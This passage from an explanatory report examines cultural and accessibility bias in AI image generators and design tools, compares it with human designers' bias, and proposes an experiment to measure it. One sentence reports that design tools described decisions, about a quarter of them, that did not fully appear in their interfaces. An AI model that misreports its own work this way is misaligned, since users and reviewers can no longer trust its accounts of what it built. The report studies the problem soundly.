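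One image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, depicted 99% of its Egyptian houses as stone and 88% of its British ones as brick. Across the four generators, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorer and more worn than those of the United States, Britain or Japan. The method doesn't compare the pictures with real housing, so it measures a lack of variety more directly than inaccuracy.

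Smaller studies report similar problems with local styles:

- In *I Recall the Past* (2025), people who tried to recreate places they remembered in China got mostly European-looking buildings.
- In *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a general model failed to produce Shanghai's shikumen houses and local materials such as granitic plaster. The researchers supplied an add-on model for the local style, but it covered only one area's architecture.
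- *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (2026) describes a study of traditional buildings in Turkey, Japan and Mexico. The generators reproduced the main forms and materials but simplified how the buildings organised space and reflected local culture.

This evidence is about image generators and mostly covers how buildings look. It doesn't establish that a language model writing constraints for a house would make the same mistakes, although the model could have learned from similarly uneven material.

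None of these studies tests whether a model's default chair suits a short person or its default kitchen suits someone in a wheelchair. *Design Theater* comes a little closer, because its 24 tasks include interfaces for people with low literacy and some of its criteria come from accessibility guidelines. The tools it tested met between 38% and 88% of the criteria for visual style, but these scores combine accessibility with other principles. The tools' explanations are also unreliable, because about a quarter of the design decisions they described did not fully appear in the interface.

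### Human designers are biased too

A single designer also has favourite materials, a recognisable style and a limited idea of who will use the product. Groups of designers can converge too. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research showing that websites became more alike after 2007 and differences in layout fell by over 30%, largely because developers adopted the same software libraries. The professionals in the materials survey may have had their own biases.

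The strongest reason to worry more about a model's bias than a designer's is that many designers may use the same model. When designers have different biases, a buyer whom one design doesn't suit can choose another. If they all accept one model's defaults, some buyers may find that nothing suits them. However, a model's defaults could be closer to what users need than a typical designer's are, especially for users the designer has never met.

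An experiment could settle which effect is larger. Researchers would give several briefs to each of many designers from different regions, and a random half of the designers would use the same model. People of different body sizes, abilities and cultures would then test the designs. The researchers would measure how far and in which direction each design missed its users' needs, and how much the designs varied within one designer's work and between designers. If the assisted designs missed in the same direction more often than the unassisted ones, the model would be adding bias. If they missed by less and varied as much, the model would be correcting the designers' own biases.

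None of the studies above makes this comparison. The closest is a large writing experiment cited by Imteyaz and colleagues, in which access to an AI tool improved individual writers' work but made the writing as a whole less diverse.
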